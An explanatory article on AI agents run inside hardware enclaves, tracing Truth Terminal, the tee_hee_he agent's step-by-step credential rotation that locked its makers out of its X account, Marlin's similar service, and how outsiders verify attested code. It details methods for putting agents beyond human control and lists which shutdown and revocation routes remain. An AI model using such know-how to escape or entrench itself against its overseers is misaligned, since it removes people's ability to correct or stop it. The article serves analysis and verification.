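# Enclave-hosted AI agents that prove independence from their human operators

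## What are enclave-hosted agents, and what are they meant to prove?

An enclave-hosted AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its actions and runs inside an enclave. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose hardware should keep even the machine's administrators from reading or altering its contents. The agent's passwords and cryptographic keys exist only there. Developers, most of them in the cryptocurrency industry, have run such agents since October 2024, usually giving them a social media account, some cryptocurrency, or both. Other AI agents also act without a person approving each step, but the developers of enclave-hosted agents claim that they themselves can no longer act in the agent's name, and they offer strangers a way to check.

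An agent can be independent of some people but not others, and only in some respects. Its developers might have no control over it while the company that supplies its language model still does. Or the agent might be the only one with access to its passwords, even though a person can still switch off its power.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software called a harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the harness as the code that provides the control loop, executes tools and lets the model act repeatedly without intervention. On each pass through the loop, the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome.

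In one turn, the code of an agent on a social network might fetch recent replies to the account, look up related passages in a database of earlier exchanges, add a standing instruction and send the whole text to the model. If the model's answer contains a command to publish something, the code publishes it with the account's access token, stores the result in the database and waits for the next turn. So the agent consists of the code that runs this loop, a language model, a memory and a set of accounts, which need not be on the same machine. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) points out that most agents rent their model, so every step of the loop sends a request to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the agent's owner pays the bill.

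Many of these agents also have a cryptocurrency wallet. A blockchain is a public log of transactions that many independent computers keep in agreement. A private key is a secret number used to sign transactions, and anyone who knows it can spend the money in the matching account. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that all participating computers run by the same rules. A token is a tradable unit that a smart contract keeps count of, and a memecoin is a token whose price depends mostly on the popularity of a joke.

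### Truth Terminal and the hidden operator

The practice began with doubt about who wrote the posts on Truth Terminal, an account on X (formerly Twitter). Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher from New Zealand, connected a language model to the account in June 2024. The model was a version of Meta's Llama that Ayrey had trained further on strange conversations between chatbots. It joked, philosophised and preached a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture. In October it endorsed a memecoin called GOAT and many traders bought in, so people now had money at stake in the question of who wrote the posts.

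Ayrey was open about his part in the account. "There's no unsupervised posting yet," he wrote in a July 2024 post preserved in Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024). According to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024), he approved the posts before publication but attributed the thinking, replies and memories solely to the bot. In an interview, CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described selecting among branches of the model's output and steering toward novelty. This gave him considerable power, because someone who picks which of many continuations the public sees can shape an account without writing any of its posts.

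Other people described the same account differently. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, presented it as an autonomous chatbot that generated its content independently; Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had given the project $50,000. Hu and colleagues write that it "independently manages" its account and its wallet. A forum reconstruction, *Truth Terminal*, describes a model that posted autonomously from its first day by typing a command into a simulated terminal. But an X user's fact-checking note of 20 October 2024, kept in the Birdwatch Archive (2024), describes a "semi-autonomous" bot whose human creator curated and posted what it wrote. The arrangement may have changed over the months, but followers had no way to find out whether it had.

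On the day of that note, Truth Terminal misspelled "groups" as "grouops". The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reported that followers thought a human had made the mistake, and that GOAT lost nearly 60% of its value by the next day before partly recovering. Ayrey replied that the bot wrote all its own tweets and that its spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter, because it imitated what it had just read. He also said that he controlled its wallet. His explanation of the typo is plausible, since language models copy the style of the text they are given, but a careless human could have made the same typo, so it was hardly evidence either way.

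AI-written text can also be passed off as human. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic blockchain initiative IC3, gives the example of a person who retypes AI output into an editor that certifies human authorship. The editor issues a valid certificate, even though an AI wrote the text.

Members of the AI company Nous Research and of two cryptocurrency groups, Teleport and Flashbots, presented tee_hee_he, an agent that ran in an enclave and posted on X. In presenting it, they used Truth Terminal as their example of what they called the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess automaton with a human player inside. Ayrey might relay his model's words faithfully, they argued, but as long as he held the account, nobody could prove that he left it alone or detect it if he changed the bot's behaviour. Promising to forget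 the password would not help, because people cannot forget on purpose or prove that they have forgotten. The account therefore needed a password that no person had ever seen.

The problem has persisted since Truth Terminal. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that people soon appeared to be posing as AIs on Moltbook, a social network that opened in 2026 for AI agents only. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with long-running agents, the agents themselves discussed how to tell an autonomous agent from a human who prompts a model by hand and passes the output off as an agent's.

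### What an enclave does

On an ordinary computer, lower layers of software control the layers above them. The operating system can read the memory of every program it runs, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. If an agent keeps a password in memory, whoever administers the machine can copy it.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a processor feature that removes this privilege. Most mobile phones contain one, which protects data such as the face template used to unlock the phone. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a common design. The chip encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips, using a key kept in registers that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates the memory and can observe which locations the program uses and when,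 but it can read the data there only in encrypted form. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single application. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so developers do not have to rewrite their software for the enclave. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. The tee_hee_he agent ran on TDX.

Isolation alone can't convince a remote observer that the right program is running in an enclave. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists three ways a dishonest party could deceive the observer. They could run the program unencrypted and claim otherwise, alter the code before loading it, or run a different program and pass it off as the right one. For example, a developer could announce an agent in an enclave and then type its posts themselves.

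### How a stranger checks

Remote attestation answers that suspicion by showing a distant party what software an enclave runs. It relies on a measurement, a cryptographic hash that serves as a short fingerprint of the software and changes if even one character of the program changes. The chip signs a statement of the enclave's measurements, and this signed statement is called a quote. According to Nous Research, the most important fields of a TDX quote are the hash of the virtual machine's image and starting parameters, the hardware configuration (which indicates whether the firmware is an up-to-date version known to be secure), the chain of signatures leading back to Intel, and the report data. The program fills in the report data with any information that should be signed alongside its fingerprint.

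To see what that last field is for, suppose a developer has published an agent's code, and a stranger wants to be sure that the agent's messages come from that code.

1. The manufacturer has built a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip hashes the software that it loads. Call this measurement *M*.
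3. Inside the enclave, the software generates a fresh key pair: a private key *sk*, which it never sends out, and a public key *pk*.
4. The stranger sends a nonce *n*, a random number for one use only.
5. The software places *pk* and *n* in the report data. The chip signs everything together, which gives the quote *Q* = Sign(*M*, *pk*, *n*).
6. The stranger checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for *n* in the quote, since an old recording could not contain it. Then the stranger compares *M* with the measurement that the published code ought to produce.

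If everything matches, the stranger knows that software with the fingerprint *M*, running on a genuine chip, gave *pk* as its public key. Any message whose signature verifies under *pk* must have been signed with *sk*. The published code generates *sk* inside the enclave and contains no instruction that would reveal it, so the enclave must have signed the message.

Without *pk* in the quote, the developer could run the honest program on one machine, collect a valid quote from it, and answer the stranger from a laptop. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which applies the same procedure to confidential safety tests of AI models, explains that including the key ties the conversation to the measured software, and not merely to some machine that can present a valid report. In the terms of *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026), the enclave is the attester, and the stranger is both the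 verifier, who appraises the evidence, and the relying party, who acts on the result, though larger systems often split those two roles.

Report data can hold things other than a key. The makers of tee_hee_he had their program write its X account name there right after it reset the password.

A valid quote identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is any good. Gloria Z notes that a program which sends all its data to another server destroys confidentiality even though the chip's encryption works as designed. That program's attestation would pass every check above, so someone also has to read the code. The stranger also relies on the manufacturer for honest certificates and for a chip that resists attack. Allen and colleagues stress that enclaves defend against hostile software but are not claimed to resist physical tampering. Hu and colleagues make the general point in their definition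 of "trustlessness", the blockchain term for not having to trust any single third party. They write that it often only moves the trust to code, hardware or governance.

### Four claims that people run together

When developers call an agent "autonomous" or "sovereign", they may mean any of four things.

Exclusive control means that only the enclave holds the secrets needed to act as the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) uses "sovereign" for roughly this condition, in which no one, including the deployer, can extract the agent's keys, inspect its state or sign in its place. The paper's sovereign agent still has a human principal, who holds the owner keys, sets the objective and collects the profit.

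Non-interference means that nobody changes what the agent does while it runs. Exclusive control does not guarantee this. For example, an enclave could keep its password secret from the developer while its loop code fetches new instructions every morning from a file that the developer edits. The developer would then decide every post without ever learning the password.

Irrevocability means that nobody can take control back later. It depends on the agent's code and the rules for replacing that code. The tee_hee_he program contained a timed release that revealed the account's credentials to its makers seven days after launch. Until then the makers could truthfully say that they had no access, and the published code showed when that would end.

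The last claim, that nobody can stop the agent, is the most ambitious. The developers of tee_hee_he did not claim this about their agent. It ran on a single machine, and Nous Research wrote that they could "simply pull the power plug".

tee_hee_he offered exclusive control and non-interference, with respect to its makers, for one week. The non-interference had a stated exception, because the makers trusted OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to language models, to run the model faithfully. Their post calls the agent "truly autonomous", which can only mean that it had this limited independence from its makers for that week.

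Definitions in the research literature do not match these four claims either. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines operational independence as the ability to perform tasks without real-time human oversight. An agent that runs unwatched meets this definition even if its developer keeps a copy of every password. Hu and colleagues distinguish more sharply between autonomous agents, which act without continuous oversight but which some higher power may still be able to override, and sovereign agents, which no higher power can override.

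The claims also call for different technology because each depends on a different security property. Exclusive control requires confidentiality (keeping secrets), non-interference requires integrity (preventing alteration), and unstoppability requires availability (staying in operation). An enclave provides confidentiality and integrity but not availability, since whoever has the machine can switch it off. A public blockchain provides strong integrity and availability, but everything on it is visible by default, so a smart contract cannot keep a password secret. Developers who want an agent to own an ordinary social media account therefore use enclaves, and those who also want the agent to keep running if its host shuts down look for ways to combine enclaves with blockchains.

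### Intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy

Part of the confusion arises because AI researchers and blockchain developers use "autonomous" differently. In AI, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and learns rather than only following fixed rules. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous because it resists tampering, censorship and shutdown. Allen and colleagues call the first intelligence autonomy and the second execution autonomy. They write that current AI agents have substantial intelligence autonomy but not necessarily any execution autonomy, since an administrator can shut down their servers. They criticize advertising for "agentic wallets", which suggests that an agent becomes autonomous once it can pay for things. A wallet lets software make payments without waiting for human approval. This is automation, which a conventional bank's programming interface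 can also provide, and it doesn't make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down.

Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. A smart contract that pays out a fixed sum on a fixed date has a great deal of execution autonomy and no intelligence. A coding agent that works unaided for a day on a company's server has intelligence but little execution autonomy. Enclaves affect only execution autonomy, mostly by making the agent harder to tamper with. Truth Terminal's followers could have used attestation to check whether Ayrey was able to post from the account, but not to settle whether "the agent" was the model, the ideas in it or the bot, a question Ayrey himself raised in the CIP interview.

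An agent's execution autonomy depends on all of its parts, including those outside the enclave. Different actors supply the components that shape an agent's behaviour, and *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) concludes that trust has to extend to all of them. In an everyday example from Gloria Z, someone runs a personal bot in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and confirms by attestation that it is exactly the right software. But the bot gets its answers from Anthropic's Claude over the network, so Anthropic receives the prompts. Hu and colleagues observe that the model provider can also halt such an agent immediately by closing its account.

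The table lists who might control each part. The operator builds, launches and runs the agent, and the host controls the physical machine. Sometimes the operator and host are the same people.

| Part of the agent | Outside party that might control it | What that party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Loop code and standing instructions | Operator before launch; holder of update rights afterwards | Write or substitute code that obeys a person or gives away the keys |
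| Memory | Operator or host, if the database lies outside the enclave | Add, delete or alter the records that go into each prompt |
| Language model | Model provider | Read the prompts, change the answers, refuse service |
| Email and social media accounts | Platform; operator, if an old password, recovery address or open session still works | Suspend the account or hand it to someone else; post in the agent's name |
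| Wallet | Operator, if a person has seen the private key | Sign transfers and empty the wallet |
| Machine and network connection | Host | Switch the agent off, cut its connection, attack the hardware |

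## How did the tee_hee_he agent lock its makers out of its accounts?

The tee_hee_he agent went live on 29 October 2024 with an X account whose password its makers knew. To lock themselves out, they typed that password into a program running in an enclave. The program replaced it with one that no person had seen, then removed the other ways to get into the account.

### The makers and their requirements

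Six people from Nous Research and Teleport built the agent and signed the work with their online handles: ropirito, sxysun, socrates1024, karan4d, rpal_ and dillonrolnick. Teleport is a project of Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain.

Teleport had used enclaves with X accounts before. According to the project's own site, Account-Link, it let an account's owner give someone else a limited right to post from the account, as a token that the recipient could trade or give away. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, by Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, describes a livestreamed magic show built on the same software. Volunteers from the audience gave the show's app permission to use their accounts, and the app posted one tweet from each. The permission X granted the app covered far more than one tweet, so the team kept the access credentials in an enclave whose code could post only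 once per volunteer, with a smart contract keeping count.

Sun and colleagues call this partial encumbrance. Encumbering a password or key means putting it under the control of software that limits its use in ways even the nominal owner cannot get around. The volunteers still owned their accounts and could withdraw permission in X's settings at any time. For higher-stakes applications, the team was considering full encumbrance, in which the enclave takes over the whole account, as tee_hee_he's enclave did.

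*Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), Nous Research and Teleport's description of their code, lists three requirements for an autonomous agent. The first is exclusive control of its accounts and resources. The second is verifiable independence, which means outsiders must be able to check that no human intervenes. The third is irrevocable delegation: "Control transfer to AI must be technically irreversible."

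The agent's confidential virtual machine used Dstack, a framework from the company Phala for running ordinary packaged applications inside an enclave. According to Nous Research, the machine had no administrator login and no server for remote access.

According to Phala's timeline of the launch day, the agent started at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time and its makers announced it at 4:11. At 4:45 somebody created a memecoin called TEE on Ethereum. Phala reports that its fully diluted valuation, the price multiplied by all the tokens that could ever exist, reached $45 million. The headline of ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* has a similar figure, 40 million within six hours. The makers did not release all the code until 7:19, so the earliest buyers, who were drawn by the agent's independence, could not have read the full program.

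Nous Research and Phala both say that the token had no connection with the agent or its makers. Phala adds that the attestation makes this easy to verify, but that is true only for the agent. Anyone who reads the attested code can see whether the program creates or manages a token, but the code has no record of what the agent's six makers bought or sold from their own wallets.

### The credential rotation, step by step

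An account on a platform like X has several entrances, because platforms expect people to forget their passwords and change their phones. Credential rotation has to deal with all of them. The tee_hee_he program did it by operating a web browser inside the enclave, in roughly this order:

1. It asked the makers for the address and password of a mailbox at Cock.li, an email provider, and checked that the mailbox had no recovery options. A backup address or phone number would have allowed the makers to reset the mailbox's password later.
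2. It generated a new password for the mailbox and set it. The makers could no longer log in with the old one to read messages about the X account.
3. It logged in to X and set a new password there too, which closed the ordinary login page to the makers.
4. It made the Cock.li mailbox the account's linked email address. X sends password-reset messages to the linked address, so anyone who can read mail there can take the account.
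5. It deleted any linked phone number, so the makers could not reset the password by text message.
6. It disconnected all apps. An app that the makers had authorised earlier could otherwise have gone on posting without the password.
7. It ended all existing sessions. A browser in which a maker had already logged in might otherwise have stayed logged in.
8. It obtained a new access token for the agent's own use.

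The program took control of the linked mailbox before changing the X password. Otherwise, the makers could have requested a password reset, read the email and taken the account back.

The mailbox has the same problem, since it usually has a recovery address, which is another account that somebody controls. Nous Research considered running an email server inside the enclave, but chose Cock.li because a mailbox there does not need a recovery address and the password-change page is easy to automate. An email server in the enclave would also have needed a domain name, and whoever controlled the domain could have redirected the mail.

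Nobody can recover the mailbox, so the agent would lose it for good if the enclave lost the password. The procedure also blocks only the usual ways of logging in or recovering an account. Someone might still persuade staff at Cock.li or X to hand over the account.

Nous Research says other cryptography could not have locked the makers out without special hardware, because an agent with exclusive ownership must store a secret and compute with it where no person can see. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but Sun and colleagues explain that the party making the proof has to hold the data, and so could steal the password. Multi-party computation splits a secret among several computers. They write that this can sometimes work, but only if the people running those computers do not collude.

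### The access token and the app behind it

The last step of the rotation used OAuth, which X's *OAuth FAQ* describes as a protocol that lets users approve an application to act for them without sharing their password. In the older version that X still supports, the app first requests a temporary token from X. The user then logs in on X's own page and approves the app. X sends the user's browser back to an address that the app's owner has registered, with a verification code. The app exchanges the code for an access token and a matching secret, which it uses for all later requests.

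The agent was also the "user" here. The enclave opened a local web address to receive the code, logged in to X through its browser and approved the request. The resulting token covered reading, posting and direct messages, which matches the broadest of the three permission levels listed in X's *Apps*. Nous Research preferred using the token to continuing with the browser because the interface is cleaner and less likely to trigger X's detection of unusual activity. The program then posted every 30 minutes.

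However, each access token belongs to a particular app, which someone with a developer account has to register. Nous Research and Teleport list a "Twitter developer account" among the things needed to run the agent. No public document seems to name the account's owner, but it was probably one of the makers. Phala writes that the makers gave the agent API keys (the passwords that programs use with online services) and other secrets when they started it. The login procedure also suggests that a maker owned the developer account. According to X, developers can generate access tokens for their own accounts directly, so the agent would hardly have needed to go through the approval steps if tee_hee_he's account had owned the app.

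The app's owner could not have posted as tee_hee_he with the app's keys alone, because posting also required the agent's access token and token secret, which the enclave kept. X offers a command that cancels an access token, but the app has to present that same token to use it. However, the developer dashboard, as X described it in late 2024, allowed an app's owner to delete the app or regenerate its keys. Either action would presumably have stopped the agent's posts, because the enclave's credentials would no longer have worked.

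So if the makers owned the app, they could probably stop the agent from posting without being able to post as the agent. The agent still had the account's password and could in theory have gone back to using the browser, but the published procedure doesn't include that fallback.

At least some of the makers probably knew about this weakness. In their write-up of the magic show, Sun and colleagues had noted that the owner of the X developer account could halt the show by revoking access, which they called one of the most unsatisfying limitations. They suggested encumbering that account as well. Based on the handles sxysun and rpal_, two of the four people who wrote the write-up, Xyn Sun and Roshan Palakkal, seem to have also worked on tee_hee_he.

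### Why the wallet was easier

The agent's Ethereum wallet needed none of this work. The program generated the wallet's private key inside the enclave and never sent it to any outside service, so no one had an earlier copy. Ethereum also has no help desk, linked phone number or "forgot password" page that someone could use to gain access.

X stores the password separately from the account, so an account that a person once controlled can pass to an enclave with its name and followers intact. An ordinary Ethereum address, however, is derived from its private key, so the key cannot be changed. If a person has ever seen the key, the agent cannot lock them out of that address and has to generate a new key and move the money.

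Nous Research finds it ironic that cryptocurrency seems a natural fit for such agents largely because a private key is easy to hand over completely.

### What the quote established, and when

If the program had produced its quote as soon as it started, the quote would have shown that the published software was running in a real enclave, but not that the software had an X account. The makers could have kept the account, posted from it themselves and pointed to the quote as evidence that a machine was writing the posts.

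The makers avoided this by having the program request the quote immediately after resetting the account's password and include the account's name in the quote's report data. The published code requests the quote only if the reset worked. A valid quote from that code containing the name tee_hee_he therefore shows that the enclave had just set a password for that account. According to the code, the enclave would not reveal the password for seven days.

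The timing of the quote leaves a small security gap. In Nous Research's description, the program changes the X password before it changes the linked email address and removes phone numbers, apps and sessions. If "immediately after" is literally true, the quote existed while some of these ways into the account were still open. The code would normally have closed them moments later, but a maker who switched off the machine in between would have had a valid quote and perhaps a phone number that could still reset the password. It would have been safer to request the quote only after confirming that every step had succeeded.

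The evidence is less direct for later moments. The makers saved the quote in the public code repository, and it would still verify a year later, even if the machine had been off since the first evening. The posts carried no signature connecting them to the enclave, so followers who read one on the third day had to infer that it came from there because only the enclave had the credentials and nothing had happened since to change this.

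### The release after seven days

The timed release printed the account's credentials to the program's debug log, which developers use to find faults. Nous Research describes this as a safety and upgradeability feature that lets a human administrator recover the account or move it to a new AI owner.

Nous Research and Teleport's third requirement is an irreversible transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the "7-day recovery period for admin access" that they list as a security feature on the same page. The transfer was temporary, and at most the makers could not end it early, because the release date was in the measured code, which they could not edit. That assumes they could not give the program a false date.

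A temporary lockout may still have been the better choice for a first experiment. If the program had been designed never to release the passwords, a fault could have left the account silent or posting nonsense, with nobody able to repair it. But the release depended on the program still running on the seventh day. If the machine had failed earlier and the enclave had kept no recoverable copy of the passwords, the makers would have lost the account along with the agent. That risk also gave them a reason not to interfere by shutting down the machine.

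After the release, anyone who logged in with the revealed password could delete the agent's posts from its independent week and read the direct messages people had sent it. Printing the password did not cancel the agent's own access token, so the enclave and a person could both post from the account. Followers, like those of Truth Terminal, could not tell whether the agent or a person had written a post. To restore the agent's exclusive control, the makers would have had to rotate the account's credentials again and publish a new quote. The agent may have kept exclusive control of its wallet, since the description of the release mentions only the account's credentials and not the Ethereum key.

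There appears to be no public record of what happened when the week ended on 5 November. The makers seem not to have described the release or said whether anyone used the password. The repository's public history shows a code change on 7 November, so somebody was still working on the project, but the change does not show who controlled the account. The evidence for tee_hee_he's independence therefore covers only posts up to 5 November.

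### A checklist, and a later attempt by Marlin

The procedure also works on other platforms. Someone setting up an agent has to list everything the platform accepts as proof of account ownership, and replace or remove each item from inside the enclave. On some platforms the list will include things that tee_hee_he's makers did not mention, such as backup codes, passkeys or the right to appoint other users as managers. If any item depends on a second account, that account must be secured in the same way. The code must also either never reveal the new secrets or state openly when it will.

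Marlin, a company that rents out enclaves under the name Oyster, built a similar service called the *Twitter Agent Service* and announced it on its forum in April 2025. Marlin promises that the service will keep an account's API keys and access tokens in an enclave, and let other applications there post from the account in a way that outsiders can verify. These applications need not be AI agents, and Marlin's example includes a program that waits for a smart contract to request a tweet.

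An undated design note, *Oyster twitter agent*, describes the procedure. The operator creates a mailbox that destroys itself after ten minutes, uses it to open a new X account, and applies for developer access from that account. Inside the enclave, a language model operating a browser then resets the X password, logs in to X's developer portal and regenerates all the app's tokens.

The last two steps are the biggest improvement. Because the agent's X account owns the developer app, the operator loses the app along with the account and can no longer silence the agent by deleting the app or changing its keys. Regeneration also invalidates any token the operator copied beforehand.

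Marlin's handling of email is more doubtful. tee_hee_he took over its mailbox, whereas the agent in Marlin's note relies on the mailbox disappearing. Until then, the operator may be able to read the mailbox and request another password reset after the agent's. The method also depends on the email service never issuing the same address to someone else. Marlin may have changed its approach, since its deployment guide, *Integrate Twitter Agent Service into Your Enclave Application*, asks the operator for the mailbox's password, which suggests an ordinary mailbox.

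| Way back into the account | tee_hee_he | Marlin's service |
|---|---|---|
| Old X password | Replaced inside the enclave | Replaced inside the enclave |
| Linked mailbox | Taken over, with a new password | Left to expire in the design note; operator supplies its password in the guide |
| Recovery options of the mailbox | Checked: none allowed | Not mentioned |
| Phone number and open sessions | Removed | Not mentioned |
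| Tokens issued earlier | All apps disconnected | Tokens of the account's own app regenerated; other apps not mentioned |
| Developer app | Probably stayed with a maker | Belongs to the agent's account |
| Release written into the code | After seven days | None described |

Marlin's service also creates its passwords differently, deriving them from a key that a key-management service issues to the enclave. An agent that restarts can request the key again and work out the same passwords, whereas tee_hee_he might have lost its passwords in a power cut. But anyone else who obtained the key could work out the passwords too, so keeping the operator out depends on the key-management service.

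A language model can probably handle the reset better than a fixed script when X rearranges its pages. But the setup in Marlin's guide requires an OpenAI API key, so the model appears to run on OpenAI's computers. If the text or screenshots sent to the model include a new password or reset code, that secret leaves the enclave. Someone checking the service should look for this in the code.

Marlin gives outsiders a web address they can query to verify the encumbrance, instead of a single saved quote. This could keep the evidence from going stale, as tee_hee_he's did, if each query produced a new quote and rechecked the account's settings, but Marlin's guide does not explain what the query checks. The guide's example configuration also requests the "latest" version of Marlin's software, a label that the publisher can move to different code at any time. tee_hee_he's configuration prevented such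 a substitution by identifying its software by hash.

### Signing the posts instead

Nous Research mentions a much simpler design. The agent could sign every message with a key made in the enclave, and followers would count only signed messages as its own. The makers could keep the X password, because anything they posted would lack a valid signature. With the public key in the quote, followers could check where each post came from without considering who might have had the password.

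This would have shown who wrote a given post, which is what Truth Terminal's followers were asking. It would also have kept working after a change of platform, since a signature is as valid on a website or in an email as on X.

But the makers would have kept considerable power over the account. They could have deleted signed posts, withheld others, or added unsigned ones under the agent's name and picture. Signatures prove authorship only to readers who check them, and most do not. A false post about a token can move its price before anyone checks. The rotation was meant to protect readers who never check by keeping the makers from using the account at all.

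Nous Research would prefer that the platforms solve this problem. If X, TikTok or the payments company Stripe ran part of their login systems in enclaves that outsiders could verify through attestation, an agent could hold an account directly, without having to operate a browser and replace the login credentials.

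## How can an outsider check which code the agent runs?

Everything that tee_hee_he's makers promised depends on the enclave having run the code they published. The seven-day lockout and the deleted phone number were only lines in a source file, and a quote contains hashes instead of source code. To connect the two, a checker has to follow a chain of evidence:

1. The makers package the program, with all the files it needs, into a container image. The checker reads the source code and confirms that the image came from it.
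2. A configuration file tells the virtual machine which image to run and with what settings. The checker reads the settings and confirms that the file identifies the image by its hash.
3. When the virtual machine starts, its boot software hashes the configuration file and records the result in a measurement register. The checker works out what the register should contain.
4. Dishonest boot software could make a false record, so the checker uses other registers to identify the boot software too.
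5. The chip signs the registers in a quote. The checker verifies the signature and makes sure that Intel has not revoked the signing key and that debug mode, which would expose the machine's contents, was off.
6. The program puts the account's name in the report data, where the checker looks for it.

A single unverified step can prevent the other checks from showing which code the agent runs. For example, if the makers had built the image from different code, every later check could still succeed, but the checker would have confirmed only that an unknown program was running in an enclave.

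### Rebuilding the image

An outsider can try to check the first link by rebuilding the image and comparing hashes, but the hashes usually differ even when everyone is honest. Build tools write the current date into files, pick up newer versions of libraries or store files in a different order, and any such difference changes the hash.

A reproducible build removes these differences. *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026), from the developers of Dangerzone, a tool for opening suspicious documents safely, quotes the standard definition: anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. The checker can then confirm the first link without trusting whoever made the original image.

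Nous Research and Teleport were too optimistic in writing that anybody could download tee_hee_he's code, reproduce the measurement and compare it with the attested hash. In *TEE Meme Coin Community*, which explains how to check the agent, Phala acknowledged that the base image, which contains the operating system, was "not fully reproducible". Phala also encouraged developers to make their application images reproducible in the future, which suggests that tee_hee_he's was not. The makers' announcement had "TODO" in place of links to the quote and both images, although Phala's page supplied the missing details.

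A checker could still download the finished images and inspect them. This is practical for a short program stored as readable text, but much harder for an operating system with thousands of compiled files.

Even an exact rebuild can miss a backdoor if the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, is compromised. Everyone who uses that compiler gets the same compromised program, so comparing hashes doesn't reveal the problem. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to Dstack on the Flashbots forum, mentions this attack, a classic example from the computer scientist Ken Thompson.

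### Recomputing RTMR3

tee_hee_he's configuration file identified its application image by a SHA-256 hash beginning 50c3f8a0. Nobody could replace the image without changing this line, and so the hash of the file itself. The boot software recorded the file's hash in a register called RTMR3.

Intel TDX gives each virtual machine four such registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Software cannot simply write a value into them. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, each register starts at zero, and software can only extend it, which means that the chip joins a new entry to the current value and hashes the two together:

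m' = SHA-384(m ‖ h)

Here *m* is the current value, *h* is the new entry, ‖ means concatenation, and *m'* is the new value. SHA-384 produces 48 bytes, but the entries for tee_hee_he were 32-byte hashes, so the calculation adds 16 zero bytes to each.

Phala published three entries, in this order:

| Entry | Hash begins | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁, root-fs-hash | 5ec11fc7 | The main file system of the base image |
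| *h*₂, app-id | 70ec07c3 | The configuration file |
| *h*₃, ca-certificate-hash | ca0d145f | A certificate used to vouch for other certificates |

The checker starts with *m*₀, which is 48 zero bytes, and calculates:

- *m*₁ = SHA-384(*m*₀ ‖ *h*₁)
- *m*₂ = SHA-384(*m*₁ ‖ *h*₂)
- *m*₃ = SHA-384(*m*₂ ‖ *h*₃)

Phala reports that the result, which begins 547fcba4, matches the value of RTMR3 in the quote. The list of entries is unsigned, so anyone could have invented one. But nobody knows how to find a different list that gives the same result, so the match shows that these three entries went into the register, and in this order, since swapping two of them would change the result. A program that took over the machine later could add a fourth entry but could not erase the earlier ones.

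The second entry is the SHA-256 hash of the configuration file. Normally a checker would download the file, hash it and compare the result with this entry. This was impossible for tee_hee_he because its makers could not publish the file.

### The configuration file and its secrets

The version of Dstack that ran tee_hee_he used the configuration file to pass API keys and other secrets to the program, so publishing the file would have exposed them. Phala therefore made a zero-knowledge proof about the file.

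Phala used RISC Zero's software, which runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly on some input. Whoever checks the proof sees the program and its output but not the input. In this case the secret input was the configuration file, and the program did four things:

1. It read in a file of a fixed length.
2. It compared the text at one position in the file with the line naming tee_hee_he's image and its hash, and stopped if they differed.
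3. It hashed the whole file, compared the result with the expected hash, and stopped if they differed.
4. It output a zero to signal success.

Nobody can feasibly produce a valid proof of that output without a file that passes both tests. The checker compares the expected hash with the app-id in RTMR3. If they match, the file in the proof must be the one the boot software recorded, since nobody can find a second file with the same hash.

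However, the proof covers only one line of the file. The file also set the program's startup arguments and environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. Some of these were keys, but others could have been settings. For instance, if the code took the web address of its language model from one of these variables, the makers could have sent the agent's requests to their own computer. A checker can see from the source code which variables the program reads, but could not see the values set for tee_hee_he.

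Phala's program also compared text without interpreting it. A line commented out in the configuration file would have passed the test, even though the container software ignores comments. So would a file that started a second container beside the agent's. Nothing suggests that the makers did either, but Phala could have ruled out both by having the program output the whole file with only the secrets redacted.

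The enclave could have done the same job by running a short published program that blanked out the secrets and put a hash of the remaining text in the attestation report's data field. Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues compare zero-knowledge proofs with enclaves and write that attestation reports serve the same purpose as cryptographic proofs.

Dstack's simpler solution was to move the secrets out of the configuration file. In its instructions from about the same time, the developer encrypts the secrets separately, and the file refers to them only by name. Anyone can then read and hash the file, but its hash no longer covers the secret values, so a checker cannot tell whether somebody has changed them.

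### Why two registers contained only zeros

In Phala's printout of the quote, RTMR1 and RTMR2 are all zeros. These registers should identify the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the initrd (a small temporary file system used during startup, before the main one is available). Dstack's documentation is inconsistent about which register covers the initrd, but this doesn't matter here because both are zero.

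The agent could not have run without a kernel. The registers start at zero, so the zeros in the printout mean that no software recorded the kernel or initrd in them.

The most likely reason is that tee_hee_he's firmware, the first code that runs when the machine starts, was built with recording in these registers switched off. Dstack uses firmware from the open-source project EDK II, which comes in two configurations for Intel TDX. EDK II's *TDVF Overview* says that Config-B always supports this recording, while developers can switch it off in Config-A when they build the firmware. *Audit of dstack* (2025), by the security firm zkSecurity, found that Dstack was still using Config-A in mid-2025, so tee_hee_he's firmware was probably a Config-A build too.

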